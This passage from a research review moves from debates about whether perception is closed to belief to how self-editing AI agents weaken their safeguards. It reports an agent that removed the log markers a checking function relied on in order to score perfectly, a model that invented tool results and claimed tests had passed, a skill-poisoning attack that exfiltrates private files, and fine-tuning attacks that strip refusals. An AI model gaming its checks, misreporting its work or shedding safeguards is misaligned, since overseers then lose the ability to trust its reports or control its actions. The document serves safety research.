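The illusion also occurs in touch. When blindfolded people traced raised versions of the figure with a finger, the line with arrowheads had to be 30% longer to feel equal. In the same study, it had to be 28% longer to look equal. People blind from birth, including some who cannot detect light at all, feel the illusion about as strongly as sighted people do. They seem unlikely to have learned it from pictures or carpentry.

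Amir and Firestone also find serious problems in the data from the 1960s. The researchers excluded many participants whose answers seemed confused, including more than half of some groups. Some of these participants chose the line with spreading fins every time, as someone with a very strong illusion might. When all participants are included, the Zulu group's results are closer to those of the Western groups. Some fieldworkers who used interpreters could not be sure exactly what participants had been told. The explanation based on square corners also fits poorly, since most of the non-Western groups lived in rectangular houses and the mine workers spent their days around tunnels and railway tracks.

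Other studies found different patterns. In the early 1900s, W. H. R. Rivers found the strongest illusion among the Urali and Sholaga people, who lived in the jungles of southern India, rather than among the English. In a later South African study, rural Xhosa people were more susceptible than urban ones.

This evidence makes it unlikely that people need a particular upbringing to see the illusion, but it does not show that upbringing has no effect on the illusion's strength. The cataract study tested whether children saw the illusion, and was not designed to measure small differences in how strongly they saw it. Amir and Firestone say that they cannot account for every difference between the groups.

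### Inborn is not the same as unchangeable

An illusion could be present from birth and still weaken with experience. Pepperberg and colleagues found that Alex stopped reporting the illusion after seeing the figures many times, and they note that repeated exposure also weakens or eliminates it in people. This weakening matters more for encapsulation than the dispute over culture does, because it involves the illusion Fodor used as his main example. But the weakening need not involve beliefs. Someone who has only read that the lines are equal has the same belief as someone who has looked at the figure hundreds of times, but repeated looking seems to be what weakens the illusion.

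*Low vision aids and age are associated with Müller-Lyer illusion* reports that, among children aged 4 to 17, those born with impaired vision experienced a stronger illusion than those with healthy vision. The illusion was weaker in older children and in those who had used aids such as magnifiers. Children who use such aids may differ in other ways, so the study does not prove that the aids caused the difference. Still, its results fit the idea that visual experience reduces a bias that children already have.

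Culture may also affect how people see other figures. The Coffer illusion is a pattern in which people can see either rectangles or circles. According to *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of participants from the United States and Britain saw only rectangles or saw them first. Among Himba people from traditional villages in Namibia, 96% saw only circles or saw them first.

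Amir and Pitt (2026), in *What does it mean for culture to 'shape' cognition?*, describe four possibilities that help interpret such differences. Culture might favor one mental process while leaving the alternatives intact, cause unused alternatives to disappear, create a new process, or have no effect. Someone who sees rectangles first but can then find the circles has kept both ways of seeing, while someone who could never find the circles, even with help, might have lost one, which would make their vision less capable. Counting what people see first doesn't distinguish these cases.

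### Do people see what they want to see?

Long experience may influence perception. Many psychologists have claimed that a person's current beliefs, wishes or moods also change how things look. If they are right, vision is open in exactly the way Fodor denied.

In a famous 1947 experiment, Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children saw the coins as larger than rich children did. Later researchers could repeat the result only when children judged the coins from memory. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, count more than 175 papers published since 1995 that report effects of this general kind. The reported effects include hills looking steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, desirable objects looking closer, and gray pictures of bananas looking slightly yellow.

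Firestone and Scholl argue that none of these studies provides compelling evidence that thought changes perception. They identify six common pitfalls:

- Researchers look for an effect where their theory predicts one, but do not check that it disappears where the theory says it should.
- They mistake a change in what people judge or conclude for a change in what people see.
- Participants guess the purpose of the experiment and answer accordingly.
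- The images differ in simple features, such as brightness, as well as in meaning.
- People pay attention to different things, which changes what their visual system has to work with.
- The task measures memory or recognition instead of perception.

Their tests of the first pitfall are especially clever. Some people once suggested that the painter El Greco made his figures unnaturally long because an eye defect made the world look stretched to him. But the defect would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so a painted figure would have matched a real one only if he gave it normal proportions.

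Firestone and Scholl applied the same reasoning to a report that thinking about one's own unethical actions makes a room look darker. In the original experiment, people rated the brightness of the room with a number. In the new version, they chose a matching patch from a range of grays. Suppose that guilt makes everything look 10% darker. A room of brightness R then looks like 0.9R, and a patch of brightness P looks like 0.9P. The two match when

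0.9P = 0.9R, so P = R.

Guilty participants should therefore have chosen the same patch as everyone else. But they chose a darker one, so the effect could not have come from a general darkening of what they saw.

A second experiment gave a similar result. People who hold a wide rod across their body give narrower estimates of the gap between two poles, supposedly because the rod makes the gap harder to walk through. The effect persisted when people gave their estimate by having the experimenter adjust another gap, even though the rod should have made that gap look narrower too and so cancelled the effect. Further experiments traced the effect to the demands of the task.

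These tests are convincing for the effects they examined, but they have limits. The errors cancel completely only if the distortion affects both things equally, and guilt might conceivably darken a whole room more than a small patch. The method also does not apply to every claim. If someone compares a gray banana with a plain gray square, there is no reason for the square to look yellow too, so it would not cancel the effect.

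Critics can also object to how Firestone and Scholl draw the boundary around perception. They treat closing one's eyes as a change to the input of vision, and treat some effects of attention in much the same way. But if a person's goals constantly steer attention, those goals strongly influence what the person sees, even if visual processing itself stays the same. Churchland had earlier objected that many nerve pathways run from higher areas of the brain back to visual ones. Firestone and Scholl accept that these pathways exist, but point out that visual areas are also involved in imagination and memory, so a signal sent to them may not affect perception.

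Their conclusion is also about the quality of the evidence. The other explanations for many experiments suggest that any effects of beliefs and wishes on perception are too small or too rare for decades of research to have demonstrated clearly, but they do not prove that such effects never occur.

### Influence without access

Even a clear case of cognitive penetration might not refute encapsulation. The philosopher Sam Clarke argued in 2020 that some penetration is compatible with it, because thought can affect how a process works without giving it any information. Suppose looking for a friend in a red coat made a person's visual system more sensitive to red. The person's goal would have changed how vision works, but vision would still have no access to the belief that the friend is wearing red, or to anything else the person knows about the friend.

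A process can also learn from its own input while remaining closed to what the person knows. When a picture could show either of two shapes against a background, people tend to see the familiar one, such as the outline of a woman, as the object in front. Firestone and Scholl explain that this effect disappears when researchers turn the picture upside down, even if they tell people what the upside-down shape is, so knowing what the shape represents is not enough to produce the effect. Vision seems to have become sensitive to certain outlines through repeated exposure.

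The same may be true of the Müller-Lyer illusion. Hundreds of exposures to the figure could change how the visual system processes it, even if being told that the lines are equal does not.

### What a stubborn illusion can prove

The persistence of an illusion is also weaker evidence for encapsulation than it first appears. People know that the lines still look unequal after they measure them, but they usually have no idea whether the difference has become a little smaller. Suppose that vision combined its own estimate with the person's knowledge, and gave the knowledge a weight of w. An illusion that started at 19% would become

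(1 − w) × 19%.

If w were 0.1, the illusion would fall to about 17%. The lines would still look clearly unequal, and the viewer would probably notice no change, even though knowledge had affected perception. McCauley and Henrich knew of no evidence that knowledge has such an immediate effect on this figure, but to rule out an effect this small, researchers would have to measure the illusion before and after telling people that the lines were equal.

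A process that ignores a piece of information may still have access to it. A judge might hear a witness and give the testimony no weight. Similarly, vision might have access to a remembered measurement but rely much more on signals from the eyes.

The Müller-Lyer illusion is unusually persistent, so using it as the main example also favors encapsulation. McCauley and Henrich describe experiments in which people got rid of other illusions by viewing the drawings from a sharp angle or walking around them. Churchland's example is a bright triangle that people see between three black circles with wedges missing. The triangle tends to disappear if they think of the circles as separate objects and concentrate on one of the wedges. Fodor could reply that these viewers changed the input or their attention, but his case would then depend on that explanation as well as on the persistent illusions.

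### Does closure do people any good?

Even if vision is mostly closed to a person's current beliefs, it does not follow that people benefit from this. Fodor thought they do, because closed perception can contradict a false belief, but there is little direct evidence of this benefit. The experiments on illusions and penetration measure only how open perception is. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar people whose perception differs in openness and see who makes fewer mistakes or is harder to mislead.

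Some indirect evidence comes from studies of natural scenes. Catherine Howe and Dale Purves used a laser scanner to record how far away everything was in images of grass, trees and hills. They searched the images for patterns that matched the Müller-Lyer figure. Amir and Firestone report that lines in the version of the figure that looks longer were more likely to come from objects that really were longer. This tendency was about as strong in images that included buildings. The bias behind the illusion may therefore help people judge length correctly in ordinary surroundings.

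But this would be a benefit of the assumption, not necessarily of closing it off from reasoning. A visual system that made the same assumption but also accepted ruler measurements would do just as well outdoors and better on the Müller-Lyer figure. To show that closure helps, one would need evidence that a system open to true beliefs would also let in enough false ones to make it less accurate overall. Fodor's account makes this plausible, but the evidence from natural scenes does not test it.

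The lens experiments are more direct evidence that openness is valuable, because people who could never adapt to the lenses would keep reaching in the wrong direction. Even Fodor, in his explanation, assumes that a growing animal needs this part of its perceptual system to change.

Closed perception also doesn't protect the reasoning around it, as the guard who mistook an intruder for a coat showed. A fieldworker in Segall's project reported that after testing 10 or 20 people, he had strong expectations about how people should answer. When someone answered differently, he felt an urge to ask them to reconsider. His expectations could have biased the data this way even if he heard every answer correctly.

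A drawback of closure is that it prevents part of the mind from responding to good reasons. In *Encapsulated Failures*, the philosopher Zoe Jenkin considers how this affects our duty to respond to reasons. It would be odd to call someone irrational for seeing the lines as unequal, since they cannot help it. But if they measured the lines and still believed that one was longer, they would be making a mistake they could correct.

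Cases are harder when a closed process produces a belief directly, or when the person has no ruler to measure with. One could say that people have no duty to use information that the process cannot reach. One could also say that the mind as a whole has failed, because it contains the information it needs and does not use it. Excusing the person would not make the belief true or reduce any harm it causes.

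### Override and retraining

The evidence best supports a modest version of the claim that human perception is closed to reasoning. Knowing that the Müller-Lyer illusion is an illusion does not make it go away, and most reports that beliefs or wishes directly change what people see have plausible alternative explanations. But wearing inverting lenses for a week can change how people relate what they see to how they move, and repeated exposure to the Müller-Lyer illusion can weaken it.

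For a self-editing agent, this is a reason to distinguish protection against being overridden in the moment from protection against gradual change. A safeguard might be unaffected by any argument the agent makes while it is running, just as a visual illusion persists after we check it with a ruler, and still change through months of small edits or further training. Human perception is a real example of the first kind of protection, but it provides no good example of a process that stays the same under sustained pressure to change.

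## Do self-editing agents discard their safeguards?

Self-editing agents have weakened or bypassed safeguards in several experiments, mostly as a side effect of edits that raised their scores on something else. These edits cut off information that a check needed, or made the base model less likely to refuse a harmful request. Few agents deleted a safeguard outright. The size of the problem depends heavily on what the agent practices on and what its evaluator measures.

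### How the Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself

The best-known case involves the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the coding agent that hyperagents later extended. Like hyperagents, it keeps a growing archive of agents. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few working offspring. The parent examines logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

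Over 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. For example, the agents had given themselves a more precise editing tool and had learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best one. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behavior in these runs. But the score measured only coding ability, so an edit that weakened a safeguard without affecting coding would not have lowered an agent's score.

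### A perfect score for an unsolved problem

The same researchers also used the system on a problem closer to safety. Their model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes pretended to use tools when working from a very long text. Instead of running software tests, it would write something that looked like a tool call, followed by invented results. In one log it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any. Sakana AI, where some of the researchers work, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later read these false logs and concluded that its code had passed.

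The researchers set the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this. They tested each new agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, since an agent that invented tool results in one would probably do so in others. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for not inventing tool use. If it invented none, it could earn up to one more for using tools in all its calls to the model. Its final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

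To detect invented tool use, the agent's code added markers to the log whenever a tool ran. A separate function searched for these markers in the model's own text. If they appeared there, the model had imitated the record of a tool call without making one. The researchers hid the checking function from the agents during self-editing and told them not to change the markers.

In a run of 150 rounds, Agent 96 achieved the second-highest score, 1.67, by honest means. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use, which made invented results easier to detect. They had then tried solutions such as deleting a tool result from the model's output if the tool had not run.

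Agent 114 got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits in its line of descent by removing the markers that the checking function looked for, without solving the problem. Its new code recorded tool calls in what a comment called a "structured format", and the change looks like ordinary tidying. With no markers in the log, the function reported that the model had invented nothing.

The agent never altered the checking function, which kept working as the researchers had written it. The safeguard failed because the markers the function relied on came from code that the agent could edit. Like the laboratory's spending check when it relied on the agent's own memory, the function could not be rewritten and was always consulted, but it received incorrect information.

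Zhang and colleagues report that objective hacking was less frequent when agents could not see the function, but they do not say how much less. The archive also helped, because it recorded every change, which let the researchers discover what agent 114 had done. Sakana AI writes that markers disappeared "in some cases", so other agents may have done the same. This was a small experiment with a model from 2024. It shows that self-editing can disable a check in this way, but not how often current agents would do it.

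Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. Agent 114 shows that such a part would also need to get its own record of which tools ran, for example from the software that runs them, instead of relying on the agent's account.

### Four ways for learning to make an agent less safe

Agent 114 interfered with a specific check, but an agent can also become less safe in general while learning to do ordinary work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) called this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* and looked for it in the model's weights and in the agent's memory, tools and workflow (how it arranges calls to the model).

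To study changes to weights, the researchers tested models that had trained on self-generated material. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns by solving them. The models ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and all of them became less safe on the researchers' tests. Safety declined gradually over the 200 training steps the researchers tracked. A computer-using agent that set its own curriculum also stopped avoiding phishing websites. Extra safety training afterward helped only a little, raising one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

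In the memory and workflow tests, the researchers asked agents, both before and after self-improvement, to write malicious software. The remedies in the table were short instructions added to the prompt, one for the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, and one for the workflow to pay attention to safety when it combined answers.

| What changed | Result | Before | After | With the remedy |
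|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Agent refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, and had spent three rounds on SWE-bench tasks, writing down strategies that worked. With these notes in its prompt, it refused far fewer malicious requests, even though its weights had not changed. The fall in refusals overstates the harm, however, because about a quarter of its later responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

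The workflow agent began with a single call to the model. After 20 rounds of improvement on harmless coding problems, it made three attempts at each task and had the model combine them into a final answer. The final step tended to favor the most detailed attempt, which could also be the most harmful when the request was for malicious software.

Memory can also make an agent unsafe suddenly. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. In a related test, researchers gave seven models misleading records of past successes in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The models acted unsafely 71.8% of the time on average with these records and never without them. The researchers wrote the records themselves,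 so the test measures how models respond to bad experience, not how often they acquire it.

The experiments on tools had 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent might first write a tool for unpacking archive files, then use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. The researchers also hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of the time, though a prompt to check for danger raised this to 69.0%. These results show that agents are poor at judging the tools they adopt, but not that self-editing made them worse at it, because Shao and colleagues did not compare them with agents that could not keep tools.

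### Comparing agents that can and cannot change

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave personal assistants a series of ordinary tasks and let some of them edit their instructions, memory or tools. They then stopped the editing and tested these assistants alongside copies that had never changed. The self-editing assistants completed more of the later tasks (47.2%, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies), but they failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while the unchanged copies failed none.

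That contrast is a misleading estimate of risk because the researchers searched for tasks that only the self-editing assistant would fail. A fairer comparison includes every version of a task that the search produced. On these, self-editing assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). Even this difference may be too large, since these versions also came from a search for tasks that would separate the two.

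In one failure, an assistant wrote a tool that removed private information only on request, when it should have done so by default. The tool could still remove the information, but later tasks could now skip that step without anyone deciding to. Other assistants turned an instruction that suited one task into a rule for all future tasks, and that rule then took priority over a safety instruction.

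*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also reports that agents became less safe after learning from harmless experience, over as many as 800 steps. Together with the results on memory and workflow, this suggests that malicious users are not the only cause of the problem.

### Skills learned from harmful tasks

Malicious users can still make the problem much worse. Many agents now save successful procedures as written "skills" and look them up for similar tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a user could exploit this. The user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save the script as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard setup on another computer. The request is harmless, but the agent follows its saved skill and sends the files.

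To measure this, the researchers wrote 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated three groups of harmful tasks with three groups of related harmless ones, and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. The system kept only the library of skills between tasks, so any lasting effect of the harmful tasks had to come from the library. The researchers paired four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with different methods of learning skills, for a total of 21 combinations. All the agents used the same base model.

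The agent saved at least one unsafe skill in every combination. In 19 of them, it retrieved an unsafe skill during the final tasks, and in 15 it then caused harm. Averaged over all the combinations, harm occurred in 13.1% of the final tasks. When the researchers replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, this rate fell to 1.5%. In this experiment, the agents mostly kept unsafe behavior that someone had introduced and seldom developed it on their own.

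In two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, practice on just three harmful tasks raised the rate of later harm from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more tasks raised it only to 41.3%. Learning skills also made the agents more useful in 15 of the 21 combinations, so an evaluator that measured only usefulness would have approved the changes in most cases.

Locking the agent's original safety instructions would not obviously prevent this. The agent does not need to edit them, because the harmful procedure arrives in a new file that looks like ordinary team practice. The new ordering tool that goes straight to the supplier's payment page works the same way.

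### How selection can remove a safeguard

An agent can also lose a safeguard without learning anything harmful or trying to get around a rule. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey of security threats, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain that this can happen when the evaluator counts only completed tasks. Checking inputs, filtering outputs and asking for permission all take time and sometimes block an action that would have completed a task, so versions without these safeguards score higher. The system then builds on those versions, and the safeguards disappear without any agent deciding to remove them.

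A self-editing agent could discard a safeguard too slowly for anyone to notice. Each version might weaken a check by an amount that seems acceptable, so a reviewer who compared each version only with its parent would find nothing alarming. A comparison with the version from ten generations earlier might show that the check was gone. This would resemble the compounding errors that Tětek and colleagues studied, but it could happen even if no version reasoned badly about its goals.

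The survey presents this as something to expect from the way such systems work, and does not measure it. Its own experiments tested whether attacks would persist after researchers had planted them, which is a different question. Other warnings are similar:

- Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, another survey, call selection for useful updates "a possible mechanism" by which agents drift. They also found little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent starts changing again.
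- *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that the agent it describes may remove safety restrictions written into its harness, but offers this as a risk and not as a result.
- *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) points to a problem with archives like the Darwin Gödel Machine's. If developers tighten the safety rules, an older agent may keep the high score it earned under looser ones, and the system may go on building on it unless someone tests it again.

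### Measuring the loss

*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) provides the most direct measurements. In one of its two simulated environments, an agent worked with notes that included another user's login details. Four written safeguards told it not to use them. One labeled every login with its owner's name, and another had the agent confirm that a login belonged to the person making the request. With the main model, either of these alone kept misuse at or below 5%.

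This redundancy makes the loss of a safeguard hard to see. If an edit deletes the labels, the confirmation step still prevents nearly all misuse. So and colleagues call such a deletion "masked". If the remaining rate of misuse is at most 5%, the chance that k independent tests reveal any is at most

1 − 0.95<sup>k</sup>,

which is about 19% for four tests. After several masked deletions, the agent may depend on a single safeguard while its test results look the same as ever.

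In most of their 411 runs, the researchers proposed deleting one safeguard each round and recorded whether the evaluator accepted the change. A simple evaluator, which accepted any version that solved more tasks than its parent, let through 48% of the deletions. Five of the six agents it governed ended up unprotected. These deletions barely affected real performance, and many passed by luck. A stricter evaluator, which required a statistically significant improvement, let through only 4% and left all six agents protected.

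The stricter evaluator worked much less well when safeguards greatly reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent could solve. In the other environment, the agent had to clean up computer files without deleting any in use. When it could take only three steps per task, it solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all the safeguards and 100% with none. Removing safeguards now produced a real improvement, and the stricter evaluator left 7 of 12 agents unprotected.

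A larger test makes this worse. Suppose that deleting a safeguard raises the share of tasks solved by g, that the evaluator uses n tasks, and that σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on a task. So and colleagues approximate the chance that the stricter evaluator accepts the deletion as

Φ(g√n/σ − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.645 corresponds to the usual 5% standard of significance. If g is 0.1 and σ is 0.5, the chance is about 23% with 20 tasks and 71% with 120. More tasks make it easier to detect a genuine improvement, and if the evaluator doesn't count harm, losing a costly safeguard is a genuine improvement. The experiments agreed. When a safeguard cost 15 percentage points of performance, evaluators with 20 tasks kept all six agents protected, while evaluators with 40 tasks lost all six.

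Losing safeguards may not matter until something else changes. One agent that had lost several safeguards misused logins in 2.5% of runs with its original model. When researchers replaced that model with a weaker one, Qwen3-30B, the rate rose to 57.5%. The remaining safeguards had been enough for the original model but not for the weaker one. Two stronger models misused logins in at most 5% of runs, so the danger is mainly for operators who switch an agent to a cheaper model without retesting it.

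Because the researchers planted most of these deletions, the results show which deletions an evaluator would accept, not how often an agent would propose them. In a smaller set of runs, a language model was free to rewrite the instructions to make the agent cheaper to run. It rarely deleted a whole safeguard, but of the ten edits to safety instructions that the evaluators accepted, seven relaxed a check.

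In four of the free-rewriting runs, the researchers also locked the safeguards by restoring the original safety instructions after every edit. The resulting agents caused no harm with the original model and misused logins in only 1.9% of runs with the weaker one. They also solved more ordinary tasks than agents from the other free-rewriting runs, so the lock did not visibly hurt performance. Four runs is a small sample, however, and one agent left the locked text alone but worked against it by adding a tip elsewhere in its instructions against "extra profile/account checks".

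### When self-editing makes a safeguard better

Some edits improve safeguards instead. In the strongest case, Agent 96 made invented tool use easier to detect and removed some of it. It made these changes because its score rewarded them, which the ordinary SWE-bench score would not have done.

In three runs by So and colleagues, GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, made some safeguards stricter even though it was scored only on completed tasks. An automated judge flagged 17 of its proposed edits as weakening a check, but 13 of these had replaced the check with a stricter rule. GEPA accepted three of the stricter rules and rejected the only two edits that relaxed a check. This is mildly encouraging, but GEPA accepted the stricter rules at about the same rate as other edits, so they probably survived by chance. All three final agents kept the original rules about logins word for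 word. Two of them also added an instruction elsewhere to use the stored logins, and these two misused logins in 2 and 5 of 40 runs when tested with a weaker model.

Selecting for usefulness can also reduce harm. Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve, a system that reviews each skill when the agent saves it and again when the agent uses it. They tested it on one agent with two methods of learning skills, and included a version that judged skills only by usefulness.

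| How the system reviewed skills | Harm in the final tasks | Final tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve, adjusted to preserve useful skills | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Reviewing skills for usefulness alone removed more than half of the harm and produced the most useful agent. This is evidence that selection for performance does not always work against safety. A step that sends private files to a stranger doesn't help with a harmless task, so a careful review for usefulness may happen to remove it. But a permission check can stop the agent from completing a task, and sometimes has to in order to work. Selection is most likely to remove safeguards of this kind.

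Even with better scoring, whatever the score depends on would still need protection. Agents 96 and 114 came from the same run, which used a score that the researchers had designed to reward honesty about tools. If the system had picked its highest-scoring agent, it would have chosen the one that had disabled the check.

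## Can model weights be made to resist change?

Developers can protect a prompt or a checking program by locking the file that contains it. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is harder to protect, because it exists only in the weights, and anyone who can train the model further can change it. Some researchers have therefore tried to prepare the weights so that the safeguard still works after further training. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives changes to the weights, whether deliberate or accidental.

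Most of this research concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and fine-tune (train further, usually on a much smaller set of examples). Developers cannot lock a downloaded copy or take it back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A self-editing agent that can train its own weights has the same kind of access as these people, though usually not the same aims.

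### Why safety training is easy to undo

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, by learning to predict an enormous amount of text. Developers then train it to refuse certain requests. This later training mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge itself in place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite earlier work which found that fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities. An ability that seems gone can therefore return after a little more training.

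The basic formula for training shows why a safeguard has no special protection. At each step, the weights θ change according to

θ<sub>t+1</sub> = θ<sub>t</sub> − η∇L<sub>new</sub>(θ<sub>t</sub>),

where L<sub>new</sub> is the model's error on the new examples, ∇L<sub>new</sub> is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is the step size. Nothing in the formula refers to the old safety training. If the weights behind a refusal also affect the new task, training may change them even when none of the examples has anything to do with safety. Training on harmful examples is worse, because refusing then counts as an error.

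O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer have consistently undone safeguards that developers added after pretraining. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. On that view, tamper resistance can only increase the amount of fine-tuning and data needed.

### How TAR prepares a model

One way to make it expensive is to rehearse the attack in advance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did this with a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It works as follows:

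1. The developers give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as training that disrupts its knowledge of biological weapons. This safeguard does not have to resist tampering yet.
2. They copy the model and fine-tune the copy as an attacker might, for 64 steps.
3. They measure how well the safeguard still works in the attacked copy.
4. They measure how well the original model still handles ordinary text.
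5. They adjust the original weights slightly to improve both measurements, discard the copy, and return to step 2.

For dangerous knowledge, the researchers repeated this loop 750 times, drawing on several kinds of simulated attack. The aim is to find weights θ that minimize

λ<sub>TR</sub> · E[L<sub>TR</sub>(attack(θ))] + λ<sub>retain</sub> · L<sub>retain</sub>(θ).

The first term is the average failure of the safeguard after a simulated attack, and the second is the damage to ordinary abilities. The two λ's set the weight of each term.

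Step 5 is the difficult part because it depends on how a change to the original weights would affect the copy after 64 steps of training, and tracing that effect through every step would take too much computing power. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed displacement of the weights. It calculates which small change would improve the attacked copy and makes that change to the original.

The choice of L<sub>TR</sub> also mattered. Earlier work had tried to maximize the attacker's error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried something similar, the model's error rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack, then fell again as the attacker recovered. A loss that made the attacked copy's predictions about dangerous subjects as uncertain as possible worked better. With it, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any point in its run.

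The tests used Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks per subject. The multiple-choice questions covered expert knowledge related to weapons and hacking but were not dangerous themselves. Guessing would get 25% of them right.

| Accuracy | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Best other method, after attacks | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
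| TAR, before attacks | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, after attacks | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| General knowledge, no safeguard | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

TAR was the only method that kept accuracy close to guessing after most attacks. But it lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and it protected less well against some types of fine-tuning that differed from the simulated ones.

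TAR also protected refusals much less effectively than it protected the removal of knowledge. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. The safeguards that matter most in a self-editing agent, such as asking before it spends money, are more like refusals than like missing knowledge of virology.

### Four ways to model an attacker

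*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defenses, including TAR, by what they try to achieve and how they represent the attacker during training. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. Others let it learn but try to make its general abilities collapse as it does, so that the attacker is left with a useless model. The defenses' training objectives follow four templates.

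| Template | How it prepares the model | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Robust alignment | Keeps the model safe when its weights or internal activity change by a limited amount | Larger changes |
| Information removal | Pushes the model's internal activity on harmful text toward random noise | Training that rebuilds the useful patterns |
| Look-ahead | Simulates an attack and trains for a good result afterward | Attacks that go on for longer or take another route |
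| Coupling | Ties harmful ability to general ability, so that gaining one damages the other | Training that separates the two |

TAR belongs to the look-ahead group, whose general form is

L<sub>def</sub>(θ) = L<sub>align</sub>(θ) + λR(θ′),  θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D<sub>h</sub>).

L<sub>align</sub> is the usual training objective, which keeps the released model safe and useful. SimAttack fine-tunes the model on harmful data D<sub>h</sub> and produces the attacked weights θ′. R is a penalty based on the attacked model's behavior, and λ sets its importance. A defense meant to preserve refusals sets R high when the attacked model has stopped refusing. Setting R high when the attacked model is still good at ordinary tasks instead produces a model that becomes bad at them when attacked.

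In either case, the formula refers only to θ′, the weights at the end of the rehearsal. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a defense that uses a longer rehearsal. To save computing power, PATCHER simulates one long attack, records how far it moved the weights, and reuses that displacement for many steps of defensive training. In its main test, on a small model with 1.5 billion weights, the model trained with PATCHER gave harmful answers to 18.2% of requests in one benchmark after fine-tuning, compared with 56.0% with ordinary safety training and 91.2% with TAR.

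Longer rehearsals helped, but the gains leveled off after about 300 steps. PATCHER protected less well when the attacker had more or different data. With one unfamiliar set of harmful examples, its rate rose to 71.4%, not much better than the 76.1% for ordinary safety training. The very poor result for TAR is also hard to reconcile with the original result. The two papers used different models, attacks and measures, and such differences make it hard to judge a defense's strength from its developer's own tests.

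### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If fine-tuning revives knowledge that safety training has only hidden, a model that never acquired the knowledge should be harder to attack. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two keywords from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a small classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

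The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but they did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of biothreat knowledge. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood.

Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful text. This comparison may matter more than the 10,000-step result for an agent that keeps training on its ordinary work.

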